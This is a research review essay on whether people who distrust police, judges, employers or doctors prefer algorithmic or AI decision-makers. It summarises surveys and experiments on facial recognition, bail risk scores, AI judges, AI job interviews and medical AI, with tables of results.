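Even among people with no trust in the police, only 39% were opposed, and nearly a third took neither side. Some of them may have been weighing their distrust against a wish to see criminals caught. The survey also offers a little evidence that facial recognition could appeal as a replacement for human judgment, since 32% of respondents thought one of its benefits was being more accurate or reliable than police officers. But 75% thought it would help the police catch criminals, which is a reason to support it only if one expects the police to go after the right people.

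Black respondents were more likely than others to oppose police facial recognition, and American surveys suggest why. Pew Research Center's *48% of Black adults say police definitely would use facial recognition* reports a fear that officers would monitor Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more often than others. Pew also found that Black adults were less likely than white or Hispanic adults to think the technology would make policing fairer. These respondents could believe that the software recognises every face equally well and still expect officers to use it on them more often.

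Safeguards may do little to overcome this. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 35% of Black adults said facial recognition would be more acceptable if people without criminal records could opt out of the databases, compared with 45% of white adults and 47% of Hispanic adults. People who doubt that the police will use the technology fairly may also doubt that they will delete the photographs. But most Black adults considered it acceptable for police to scan people at public protests, so many who are sceptical of the technology do not reject it outright.

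### Replacing officers and extending their reach

Someone who fears the police has reason to favor some kinds of automation and oppose others. A red-light camera takes a decision away from an officer, while facial recognition gives the officer more people to make decisions about.

| Tool | What it does | Likely effect on contact with officers |
|---|---|---|
| Red-light camera | Records the offence in place of an officer | Less at that junction |
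| Predictive policing | Suggests where to send patrols | More in the places it selects |
| Live facial recognition | Alerts an officer to a possible match in a crowd | More for people it matches, rightly or wrongly |
| Misconduct detection | Checks officers' own conduct | Little direct effect |

British attitudes to different kinds of facial recognition are consistent with this distinction. In the Home Office survey, 97% thought it was at least sometimes acceptable for police to compare a picture from a crime scene with their database. The figure was 84% for officers photographing people they had stopped in the street, the lowest of any use in the survey. However, both figures are for the whole public, and people may have been more comfortable when a crime had already taken place.

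The general public does not always favour replacing people with machines. In Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026), a poll of 970 adults in England and Wales, respondents supported facial recognition but were sceptical about AI chatbots. Most people aren't afraid of talking to an officer, so they gain little from avoiding it.

The comparison between cameras and facial recognition has an important weakness. People in the camera experiment were reminded of a human alternative, while those in the facial recognition surveys were mostly asked about the technology by itself. The contrast may therefore partly reflect the questions, as with the surveys about government. A better test would offer the same respondents an officer, a camera that mails fines, and an otherwise identical camera that alerts a nearby patrol. If the contrast is due to fear of the encounter,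 people who distrust the police should prefer the first camera to the officer, but should not prefer the second to the officer.

The distinction probably also applies to welfare. An algorithm that approves claims could spare applicants an interview with a hostile official. But Gaozhao and Wright note that the Netherlands, Denmark and Australia have used AI to detect welfare fraud or identify people at risk of neglect, which gives officials more reasons to investigate claimants. A claimant who distrusts the welfare office could reasonably support automated approvals but oppose automated fraud detection.

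A tool that replaces officers in one task can increase contact with them elsewhere. Keiser and Miller point out that a city should consider what its officers will do instead of traffic duty. If traffic cameras free officers to stop more pedestrians, a resident who chose the cameras to avoid the police may encounter them more often.

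## Would people who distrust the courts rather be judged with the help of an algorithm?

Most people think a human judge is fairer than an algorithm. On average, Black Americans do too, although they have more reason than most to distrust the courts. The gap in perceived fairness may be smaller among Black Americans than among white Americans, as we would expect if people who distrust the courts turned to algorithms instead. Giving a judge the final say over an algorithm also seems to reassure some Black Americans less. But there is little evidence that distrust of judges causes either pattern.

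In 1977, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that law might seem more impartial to ordinary people if computers took over much of judges' work (quoted in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*). D'Amato thought some of the public believed judges could not escape their prejudices or their privileged position in society. D'Amato wrote that a computer would have no bias unless someone programmed it to be biased. Modern systems can also learn bias from past decisions.

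### Bail decisions and risk scores

Soon after someone is arrested, a judge decides whether to release them until the case is over, and on what conditions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a consensus that, because no court has found the person guilty at this stage, courts should avoid jailing people before trial unless the risks of releasing them are high enough. The main risks are that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. The judge may ask for bail, a sum of money that the defendant gets back after the trial, and a defendant who can't pay it stays in jail.

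A pretrial risk score estimates these risks from what happened to earlier defendants. Suppose 30% of past defendants with a certain age, charge and history of missed hearings failed to return to court, compared with 5% of those with a cleaner record. A new defendant who resembles the first group gets a higher score. The judge sees the score but can override it.

Public objections to such scores have a lot to do with this reliance on group averages. Pew Research Center's *Concerns over criminal risk scores focus on lack of individual focus* (2018) reports worries that the scores neglect the individual and ignore people's ability to change. Someone who distrusts judges could easily share these worries. The Bail Project, a charity that pays bail for people who can't afford it, is critical of the existing system but also opposes the scores. In *Policy Position Brief*, Cherson (2022) sets out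 the charity's view that the scores oversimplify complex cases and disproportionately harm people of colour.

Some studies compare a judge alone with an algorithm alone, and others compare a judge alone with a judge who uses an algorithm. A finding that people "prefer human judges" can therefore mean that they reject verdicts by machine, or just that they would rather the judge did not consult an algorithm. American criminal courts use algorithms, such as risk scores, to advise judges, so experiments on algorithms that decide alone test a more radical change than defendants currently face.

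### A human judge or an algorithmic one

In *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* (2022), Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues asked Americans to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce. Some read that an experienced local judge would handle the case, and others read that a fully automated system would. The second experiment, with 1,214 participants, had almost the same results as the first, with 608.

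| Average rating in the second experiment | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 9) | 6.58 | 5.65 |
| Willingness to take the case to court (1 to 11) | 8.30 | 5.36 |
| Expected speed (1 to 9) | 5.84 | 7.12 |
| Expected cost (1 to 9) | 5.54 | 4.30 |

Participants expected the algorithm to be faster and cheaper, but they trusted it less (by 0.53 standard deviations) and were much less willing to go to court if it would decide their case (by 1.04 standard deviations). The trust measure combined ratings of fairness, lack of bias, trustworthiness and predictability, so people may have had reasons to avoid the algorithm that these ratings didn't cover, such as wanting a person to preside over their divorce.

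Yalcin and colleagues also varied how complicated the divorce was. Some participants read about technical complications, such as a mortgage and an inheritance, and others about emotional ones, such as the spouse's mental health problems. Compared with a simple case, the emotional details further reduced trust in the algorithm, while the technical details had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, both kinds of complication also reduced trust in the human judge. These effects were small. People were less willing to go to court when the judge was an algorithm, and the type of complication did not detectably change the size of that gap.

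An amicable divorce is a poor test of whether people who distrust judges would prefer an algorithm, because the couple have already agreed and a prejudiced judge could do them little harm. Yalcin and colleagues based their predictions on a stable court system with no visible public dissatisfaction. They suggest that people might trust algorithmic judges more in countries where the courts have a bad reputation, but all their participants lived in the United States.

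*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes research in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-stakes health or justice cases. So although the preference for human judges is common, some people don't share it even when they have no special reason to distrust the courts.

### Can a hearing or an explanation close the gap?

If people reject algorithms because they expect no chance to speak, courts could give them one. Chen and colleagues tested this with stories in which a man called John Smith always lost. A human or an algorithm refused him a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied him bail on a drugs charge, or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

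In the first experiment, 1,710 Americans rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence. The gap seems to grow with the stakes, but the differences between the three cases could easily be due to chance.

The second experiment had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. In some versions, John had a hearing. When the algorithm was deciding, he talked to a computer that transcribed his speech so the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning followed a flowchart that anyone could check in some versions and was too complex to describe simply in others.

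| Version of the bail story | Fairness of human judge | Fairness of algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Reasoning hard to understand | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Reasoning easy to understand | 4.94 | 4.32 |

Hearings and clear reasoning made both the judge and the algorithm seem fairer, and the size of the effect did not detectably differ between them. Even when John got a hearing, the algorithm was rated less fair than a judge who refused him one. Adding the effects of a hearing and clear reasoning together suggests that an algorithm with both would be rated about as fair as a judge with neither.

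This would close the gap only if courts gave people who face an algorithm something that people who face a judge don't get. Clear reasoning could plausibly be such a benefit, since a judge's thinking can be hard to follow. A hearing is less likely to be one, because hearings are already a normal part of bail decisions.

Participants thought a hearing before an algorithm was better than none. This counts against the idea that speaking to a machine is worthless, even if robot judges can't reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument, as a feature in The Nation (2026) argues. Chen and colleagues' exploratory analysis suggests that the gap had more to do with doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than with whether John had a voice or the decision maker understood his perspective. If so, evidence that the algorithm is accurate might change people's minds, provided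 they believed it.

Reasons specific to the individual may help more than a clear method does. *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024), which studied public decision-making more broadly, found that sufficiently individualised reasons improved the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, largely closing the gap between them. The flowchart in the bail story showed how the algorithm worked, but didn't give John a personal reason for the refusal. Individual reasons also address the complaint that risk scores ignore the person in front of the court.

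### How Black, Hispanic and white Americans see judges who use AI

In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) compared groups that differ in how much they tend to trust the courts. They cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that the courts and law enforcement treated Black people less fairly than white people. Their 1,800 participants included about 600 each of Black, Hispanic and white Americans, and the sampling also took gender into account. Half the participants read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision.

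The experiment randomly varied whether the judge relied only on expertise, only on an AI tool, or on both. The tool-only version is close to a decision by algorithm alone, though a judge still issued it. Participants then answered seven questions about legitimacy and four about procedural justice, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

Average legitimacy was 3.32 for the judge who used only expertise, 3.24 for the judge who used both expertise and AI, and 3.14 for the judge who relied entirely on AI. The averages for procedural justice, in the same order, were 3.44, 3.35 and 3.21. On each scale, the judge who relied entirely on AI scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower than the judge who used only expertise.

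Those scales probably understate how strongly people reacted, because most of the questions were about judges in general. Participants also chose words that fitted the judge they had read about, such as "honesty" or "biased". On a score of positive words minus negative ones, the judge who used only expertise averaged 7.20 and the judge who relied on AI averaged 1.41, a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations. This reaction showed no sign of differing by race.

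Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants saw AI-assisted decisions as fairer than other participants did. Black participants did give higher ratings overall. Their average for legitimacy was 3.30, compared with 3.21 for white participants and 3.19 for Hispanic participants, a difference of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. For procedural justice, the averages were 3.39, 3.32 and 3.30. But these averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI, and the procedural justice ratings show a different pattern when they are separated by whether the judge used AI.

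| Decision | Participants | Expertise only | Expertise and AI | AI only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | Black | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.09 |
| Bail | Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.21 |
| Bail | White | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.15 |
| Sentence | Black | 3.59 | 3.32 | 3.49 |
| Sentence | Hispanic | 3.44 | 3.37 | 3.09 |
| Sentence | White | 3.41 | 3.37 | 3.21 |

Black participants gave the highest ratings of any group to the judge who used no AI, so their high overall ratings are not evidence that they welcomed AI. Replacing expertise with AI lowered their rating by 0.39 points for bail, the largest fall of any group, but by only 0.10 points for sentencing, the smallest fall.

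This difference between bail and sentencing is unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001), but it is hard to explain. Judges often have wide discretion over sentences, so a Black defendant who fears prejudice might see more benefit in restricting that discretion. Black participants also rated the judge who relied on AI for sentencing above the judge who combined AI with expertise, which fits this explanation. But each average comes from only about 100 people, and nobody has replicated the pattern. Race did not significantly change the effect of AI on legitimacy for either decision.

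### When the judge has the final say

People in general seem fairly comfortable with a judge who consults an algorithm. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found that participants viewed such decisions much like purely human ones but rated an AI judge as less fair. But Zellner (2025), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Trial Courts*, surveyed 519 Americans and found that using an AI sentencing tool lowered public approval of a judge.

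Reactions may differ by race in ways the average doesn't show. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration with 7,651 participants. When a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, the gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judging disappeared among white and conservative participants, but only narrowed among Black liberals. The University of Hong Kong's summary of the project, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), adds that Black participants rated this arrangement less fair than white participants did.

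Fine and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When the judge used AI as well as expertise, white participants' ratings of procedural justice barely changed, while Black participants' ratings fell by 0.12 points for bail and 0.27 for sentencing. Their test for racial differences across both decisions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.087), so this evidence is weak.

Distrust of judges could explain why giving a judge the final say reassures some Black participants less. If people want a human to catch the algorithm's mistakes, a judge they suspect of prejudice is not much of a safeguard. That judge might accept a harsh recommendation for a Black defendant and overrule a lenient one.

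The comparison between a judge alone and an algorithm alone also gives some evidence of substitution. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary based on more than 4,800 observations, reports that Black participants considered the algorithm less fair than the judge, but by a significantly smaller margin than white participants did. In the toy model, a *c* of 0.75 would produce this pattern, with distrust narrowing the human's lead but not reversing it. The same result could also occur if the two groups saw algorithms differently but did not differ in how they saw judges.

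### People who have been through the courts

Evidence from defendants and people who have spent time in jail is scarce. The experiments on courts mostly recruited members of the public online and asked them to imagine a case or judge someone else's. Some participants may well have been arrested, but the experiments were not designed to compare them with everyone else. Bansak and Paulson likewise studied how people, as observers and voters, see algorithms.

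Research on online dispute resolution comes a little closer. Yalcin and colleagues describe work by Ayelet Sela, who asked people for their views after they had gone through the process. They thought it was fair when software acted as a mediator, which helps the two sides agree, but not when it acted as an arbitrator, which imposes a decision. A bail decision is more like arbitration, though a person disputing a bill has far less to lose than one facing jail.

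Defendants could be keener on algorithms than the public is. Someone whose last bail hearing lasted two minutes may not value the chance to speak to a judge as much as a survey participant who imagines a long and careful hearing. Defendants may also have seen a judge treat similar people differently. But a defendant with several old convictions has reason to fear a score that counts them, and may prefer to take a chance on a judge's sympathy.

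A survey of defendants would also have to account for how their hearings turned out. Fine and colleagues cite research suggesting that people see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate when the outcome is favourable. Defendants who went home after a low score may therefore like the tool, while those who stayed in jail may blame it. To find out whether distrust of judges matters, researchers would need to ask defendants about judges and scores before the hearing and again afterwards.

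### Does distrust of judges explain the racial differences?

The studies suggest that distrust of the courts might make people prefer to be judged with an algorithm's help, but they don't establish it. Fine and colleagues did not test whether trust in judges accounted for the differences they found. Lower trust also can't easily explain the attitudes of their Black participants, who rated judges as slightly more legitimate than white participants did. National surveys usually find the reverse, and the discrepancy may reflect who volunteers for online research.

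Another of their results fits carry-over better than substitution. Participants who thought judges trusted AI were more likely to trust it themselves. Each extra point of trust they attributed to judges went with 0.38 points more trust in AI among white participants and 0.65 points more among Black participants. If Black participants wanted AI as an escape from judges, we wouldn't expect them to trust it so much more when they thought judges did. But participants may have assumed that judges shared their own opinion of AI, so the result doesn't show that a judge's endorsement changes anyone's mind.

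A better test would measure trust in judges before people read about a case, and then check whether Black and white participants with equal trust still react differently to an algorithm. In the experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, participants reported how much they trusted legal authorities before the story began. The public data from almost 6,800 participants could at least show whether the fairness gap is smaller among people with little trust.

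Even then, the difference among Black liberals in Chen and colleagues' study could arise because they have heard more about racial bias in risk scores and distrust the score as well as, or instead of, the judge. An experiment could separate distrust of judges from distrust of scores by telling some participants that a court has sentenced Black defendants more harshly than white defendants for the same crimes, and telling others that its sentences have been equal. If distrust of judges makes algorithms attractive, Black participants in the first group should support using an algorithm more than those in the second. Telling some of the first group that the algorithm learned from that court's past sentences would then show how much their distrust of the court extends to the algorithm.

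## Do job applicants who fear bias choose algorithmic assessment?

Women are more likely to choose an algorithm when the human evaluator is a man, and people who have experienced discrimination at work judge algorithms less harshly than other applicants do. But neither group consistently prefers algorithms to people. In the largest field experiment, most applicants chose an AI interviewer, though distrust probably had little to do with their choice.

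Research on hiring comes closer to real choices than research on courts. Researchers can let participants choose an evaluator whose assessment affects their pay, or observe what people do when they apply for real jobs, but they can't let defendants pick their judge.

### Women choosing between an algorithm and a man

*Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,107 Americans on Mechanical Turk. In the first, 118 unemployed job seekers gave details such as their sex, age and education. Each could earn $0.50 if an evaluator rated their chances of finding a job above those of another unemployed participant. They chose whether the evaluator would be an algorithm or a research assistant, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Pethig and Kroenung later paid everyone the bonus without evaluating anyone, but participants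 didn't know this when they chose.

In the second experiment, 390 participants imagined applying for their dream job at a company that let applicants choose between a human and an algorithm, and no money depended on their choice.

| Participants | Human alternative | Chose the algorithm (bonus at stake) | Chose the algorithm (imagined job) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Man | 66% | 46% |
| Women | Woman | 39% | 25% |
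| Men | Woman | 71% | 36% |
| Men | Man | 60% | 26% |

In both experiments, women were more than 20 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man. Most women preferred the algorithm to the man when a bonus was at stake, but most still chose the man in the imagined job application. Similarly, most people who expected contempt in Claudy and colleagues' retail experiment still chose a human.

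These results are less certain than they appear. The first experiment had only 76 women, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 5 to 48 percentage points. In the second, the planned sample showed no significant difference among women (44% compared with 31%). Pethig and Kroenung then recruited 200 more participants, and the difference became significant. They disclose this, but adding participants after an inconclusive result makes a false positive more likely.

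In the third experiment, 599 people imagined applying for a post in a new unit of their own company and rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). Women leaned toward the human on average, but less so when the HR manager was a man (3.52) than when the manager was a woman (3.02). The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.0498).

Pethig and Kroenung think the explanation is "relative algorithmic objectivity", meaning how much more objective someone expects the algorithm to be than the human. On an 11-point scale, women rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager but 0.27 points less objective than a female one. The difference between the two figures was not quite significant (*p* = 0.061). Women gave these ratings after stating their preference, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for another reason.

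Women may prefer an algorithm to a male evaluator because people expect evaluators of their own sex to favour them, whether or not they have ever faced discrimination. Pethig and Kroenung argue instead that women expect men to undervalue them because of stereotypes about women's abilities. But in all three experiments, men also leaned towards the algorithm when the alternative was a woman. None of the men's differences was significant, but they weren't clearly smaller than the women's either.

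The algorithm in the first experiment would also have had data on each participant's sex. Pethig and Kroenung based their questions on a real model from Austria's public employment service, which predicted lower chances of finding work for unemployed women than for otherwise identical men. A woman who chose that model to avoid a prejudiced man could have received a lower rating because she was a woman.

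### An algorithm that ignores sex

In *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022) tested whether people are more willing to be hired by an algorithm that doesn't use this information. They recruited 744 Americans as workers and 754 as managers. Workers had two minutes for each of three tasks: solving visual logic puzzles, counting zeros in grids, and a "job task" that mixed the two. They earned 15 pence for each correct answer in one randomly chosen task.

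Workers then chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. Whoever got the job received an extra 50 pence. The manager and the algorithm both knew the two workers' sex and their scores on the first two tasks, and tried to pick the one who had done better on the job task. Managers had seen the full results of 20 workers, and earned £2 if they were right about a randomly selected pair. The algorithm had learned from at least 200 workers and used this formula:

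predicted job score = 2.6 + 0.33 × puzzles solved + 0.39 × grids counted − 0.35 if the worker is a man

The formula lowers men's predicted scores because women did slightly better on the job task than men with the same earlier scores. For example, a woman who solved four puzzles and counted six grids gets a predicted score of 6.26. A man who solved five puzzles and counted six grids gets 6.24, so the algorithm hires the woman.

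The researchers varied what workers and managers knew before they chose. Managers chose whether to let the algorithm make their hiring decisions.

| Information provided | Workers who chose the algorithm | Managers who handed over to the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 47% | 34% |
| The algorithm ignores sex | 59% | Not tested |
| The formula | 51% | 32% |
| The manager's own accuracy | Not tested | 50% |

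Workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm when they knew it ignored sex (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 21). The alternative was a manager who could still see each worker's sex.

The increase was no larger among women than among men. Nor was it larger among workers who thought the original algorithm was biased against their own sex. Fear of being discriminated against may therefore not explain why workers chose the algorithm. Many may have objected to hiring on the basis of sex, whichever sex it favored.

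Self-interest also mattered, as workers were more likely to choose the algorithm if they thought it favoured their own gender more than managers did. But these beliefs were often wrong. On average, workers expected both managers and the algorithm to hire slightly more men than women. When Dargnies and colleagues paired workers with similar scores, however, managers hired women 56% of the time and the algorithm did so 85% of the time. About half of the women therefore turned down an algorithm that was biased in their favour.

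Showing participants the formula did not significantly increase their support for the algorithm. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that they may have found the formula hard to understand or thought it too simple to work. Transparency may be more useful to people checking whether an employer is breaking the rules than to applicants who have to decide in a few minutes.

The managers' reluctance to use the algorithm had more to do with confidence in their own judgment. The algorithm picked the better worker 67% of the time and managers 56%, but only a third of managers let it decide for them. Those who overestimated their accuracy were the least willing to do so. Telling managers how many decisions they had got right raised the share who let the algorithm decide to half.

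### Who finishes a real application?

In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) told randomly chosen applicants for a real web design job that AI would assess them, and told the rest that a hiring team would. Women were less likely than men to complete the application, but this gap was 36% smaller when AI was the assessor, because more women and fewer men finished. Two surveys suggested that the gap shrank partly because of how much bias job seekers expected from AI and from people.

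This is probably the best evidence of substitution in hiring. The applicants wanted a job, they didn't know which assessor other applicants had, and nobody asked them to compare AI with people. The women also had good reason to expect bias. Avery and colleagues had tech workers score the applications, and these workers scored women substantially lower than men when they could see names, but about the same when they couldn't.

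A later experiment found a much weaker response to AI. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They asked most applicants to record answers to interview questions with no interviewer present and said that either AI or the hiring team would assess the recording. Other applicants had a live online interview or just clicked a link to confirm their interest.

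| Next step | Applicants who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link | 85% |
| Live interview | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

Applicants were 3 percentage points less likely to complete the recorded interviews when AI was the assessor, a difference that could easily be chance. Having to talk to a camera or microphone instead of a person put off far more applicants than AI assessment did. Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5 percentage points less likely to finish a recorded interview. In a separate experiment with 606 people, participants thought recorded interviews were less fair and expected more competition because companies would invite more candidates.

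The small overall effect of AI assessment could hide opposite reactions from men and women, as in the web design experiment. That experiment ended in February 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so applicants in 2024 may have had a different idea of what AI assessment involves. Someone who dislikes recorded interviews may also give up before thinking about who will watch the recording.

Women who gave up may have missed out on a good rating. The AI in the 2026 study gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than professional recruiters did, and the share of women on shortlists based on its scores was over 10 percentage points higher.

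### Applicants who could choose an AI interviewer

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) ran a much larger experiment with a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and the rest could choose between the two. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the firm randomised 67,056 applications and assigned 53,660 directly to a human or AI interviewer. That leaves about 13,400 in the group with a choice.

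Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, a larger majority than chose a machine in any of the hiring experiments with imaginary jobs. These applicants also had more to lose. However, the AI only conducted the interview. Applicants in every group knew that a human recruiter would review the conversation and decide whether to make an offer. Those who feared a prejudiced recruiter could therefore use the AI to avoid being interviewed by one, but a recruiter would still judge them.

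In a survey after the interview, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported discrimination based on sex, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. This may be because the AI treated applicants more alike. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters'.

But discrimination on this scale can't explain most of the 78%. Even if everyone who would have reported it chose the AI for that reason, they would make up only about 6% of applicants. Others may have feared discrimination without having experienced it, or worried about their age or accent rather than their sex. Still, fear of discrimination would have to be far more common than reported experience of it to explain such a large majority.

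### Convenience and selection

Convenience is a more likely explanation than fear of bias. The trade publication eWeek reports in *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* that applicants could book AI interviews faster, and that the researchers mentioned convenience as a possible reason for the choice. Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* also cites flexible scheduling and immediate availability. An applicant who works night shifts might trust a recruiter completely and still choose an AI interview at 6 a.m. today over one with the recruiter at 2 p.m. on Thursday.

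Most of the applicants whom Jabarian and Henkel surveyed expected AI to benefit them and society, and these attitudes also predicted who chose the AI. Someone curious about AI may want to try it regardless of what they think of recruiters.

Applicants who chose the AI also had lower scores on tests of language and analytical skills. They may have been nervous about struggling in front of a person, or hoped that the AI would be more patient. Either would be a reason to avoid people without distrusting them. In Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the workers who chose the algorithm tended to be those who thought they had done well. The difference makes sense if people prefer an algorithm's judgment when they expect good scores and an AI interviewer when they expect an awkward conversation.

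Selection can also distort the evidence because field experiments only include people who applied. An applicant who strongly dislikes AI may avoid employers known for using it, and one who expects discrimination may not apply at all. Others apply but drop out, as in the Philippine experiment, where 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to speak to an AI. A survey of people who completed the process would miss many of those who disliked it most. *Better Together* (2025), another field experiment, partly addresses this problem by counting everyone the employer invited to an AI interview, including those who never finished it.

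A better test of distrust would offer both interviews at the same time of day and randomly vary what applicants know about the recruiter. If applicants choose the AI to escape bias, women should choose it more often when the recruiter is a man, as they did in Pethig and Kroenung's experiments. If applicants choose it for convenience, most of the preference should disappear when the recruiter is available just as soon as the AI.

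### People who have experienced discrimination at work

None of these experiments compared applicants who had experienced discrimination with those who had not. Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023) did so in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*, but they measured opinions rather than choices. They told 209 American job seekers and 302 British participants that a well-established company wanted to test its selection process. Participants recorded answers to three interview questions, some believing that an algorithm would evaluate them and others that a person would. They then rated how fair the process was and how attractive the company seemed as an employer.

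On a five-point scale, the algorithm's average fairness rating was 0.31 points lower than the human's among Americans and 0.53 points lower among British participants. Participants also found the company less attractive when it used an algorithm. But the gap in fairness ratings depended on whether participants had experienced discrimination at work, such as an employer unfairly refusing to hire them.

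| Experience of discrimination | Algorithm's fairness relative to the human's (US) | Algorithm's fairness relative to the human's (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | −0.65 | −0.78 |
| One standard deviation above average | +0.01 | −0.24 |

Participants with more experience of discrimination did not show the usual preference for a human evaluator, but they did not significantly favour the algorithm either. In the British data, they still leaned towards the human, though the difference could be due to chance.

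The gap shrank mainly because participants who had experienced more discrimination rated the human lower. They rated the algorithm only slightly higher than other participants did. In the toy model, this looks like substitution with almost no carry-over (a *c* close to 0), but with too little distrust to overcome the initial preference for the human. Koch-Bayram and colleagues could not randomly assign discrimination, so something else about these participants might also explain the pattern. For example, people who have been rejected many times may both report more discrimination and expect less from human recruiters.

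The British participants also rated specific aspects of fairness. Those who had experienced more discrimination were more favourable than others about the algorithm's consistency and ethical standards, but not about its relative accuracy or lack of bias. This fits poorly with the idea that they turn to algorithms for objectivity, though single questions are a rough way to measure such beliefs.

Some British participants read that the company had chosen its evaluator because it prevents bias and allows objective decisions, but this did not significantly improve their ratings, even among those who had experienced discrimination. Koch-Bayram and colleagues suggest that applicants may see such statements as hollow promises because so many job adverts mention equal opportunities. Workers in Dargnies and colleagues' experiment did respond when they heard that the algorithm ignored sex, but this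 was a specific fact about how it worked and came from researchers, who had no reputation as employers to protect.

Sex and ethnicity alone made no detectable difference to how participants reacted to the algorithm. Surveys that compare demographic groups may therefore miss the effect of discrimination, because members of the same group can have different experiences at work. This may be one reason Pew's 2023 survey seems to show the opposite effect, with Black Americans the least hopeful that AI would reduce racial bias in hiring.

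## Do patients who mistrust medicine prefer AI to doctors?

Patients who mistrust medicine have a lower opinion of doctors' decisions than other patients do, but the experiments don't show that they prefer AI. Reading about racial inequality in healthcare makes AI more appealing, though most people still choose the doctor afterwards. Patients who mistrust the health system also tend to doubt that it would use AI responsibly.

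Black Americans have strong grounds for group-based mistrust of medicine. *Designing with Medical Mistrust* (Baseman, Huda and Arriaga, 2026) recounts that from 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service left Black men's syphilis untreated to study the disease, even after penicillin became widely available. Hospitals were legally segregated until the 1960s. Black patients with diabetes are still more likely to have a limb amputated instead of having a procedure to save it.

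Medical algorithms have failed Black patients too. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, describe one that predicted which patients needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs to measure need, but Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have identified. Patients who know about both kinds of failure have reason to want an alternative to doctors, but also to doubt that AI is a good one.

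### How mistrustful patients rate a doctor and an AI

In *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) asked 187 Black and white Americans 12 questions about medical mistrust, such as whether doctors have the best interests of the participant's ethnic group in mind. A week later, participants imagined uploading photographs of their skin to a cancer screening website. Some read that a dermatologist would examine the photographs, and others that an AI would. Participants then rated how fair the decision was and how much they trusted it, each from 1 to 7. Lee and Rich split the participants at the median mistrust score.

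| Participants | Rating | Doctor | AI | Doctor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mistrust | Fairness | 5.99 | 5.18 | 0.81 |
| Low mistrust | Trust | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High mistrust | Fairness | 5.17 | 4.81 | 0.36 |
| High mistrust | Trust | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

The doctor's lead was statistically significant in the low-mistrust group but not in the high-mistrust group. Lee and Rich conclude that participants with high mistrust saw the doctor and the AI as equally fair and trustworthy. But a lead can be significant in one group and not in another even if mistrust makes no difference, especially when the groups are small. The relevant test is whether the lead itself changed. For fairness, the published figures give:

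change in the doctor's lead = 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45

standard error of the change = √(0.14² + 0.14² + 0.19² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.33

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.2 to 1.1, so mistrust may have eliminated the doctor's lead or had no effect on it. The result for trust is just as uncertain (a change of 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.36). Lee and Rich analysed the two groups separately and did not test this change. They did test whether the effect of having an AI depended on race and found no significant difference.

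The doctor's fairness rating was 0.82 points lower in the high-mistrust group, and the AI's was 0.37 points lower. In the toy model, these differences imply a *c* of about 0.45, but the data can't rule out 0 or 1, so they don't establish how much of the mistrust carried over to the AI.

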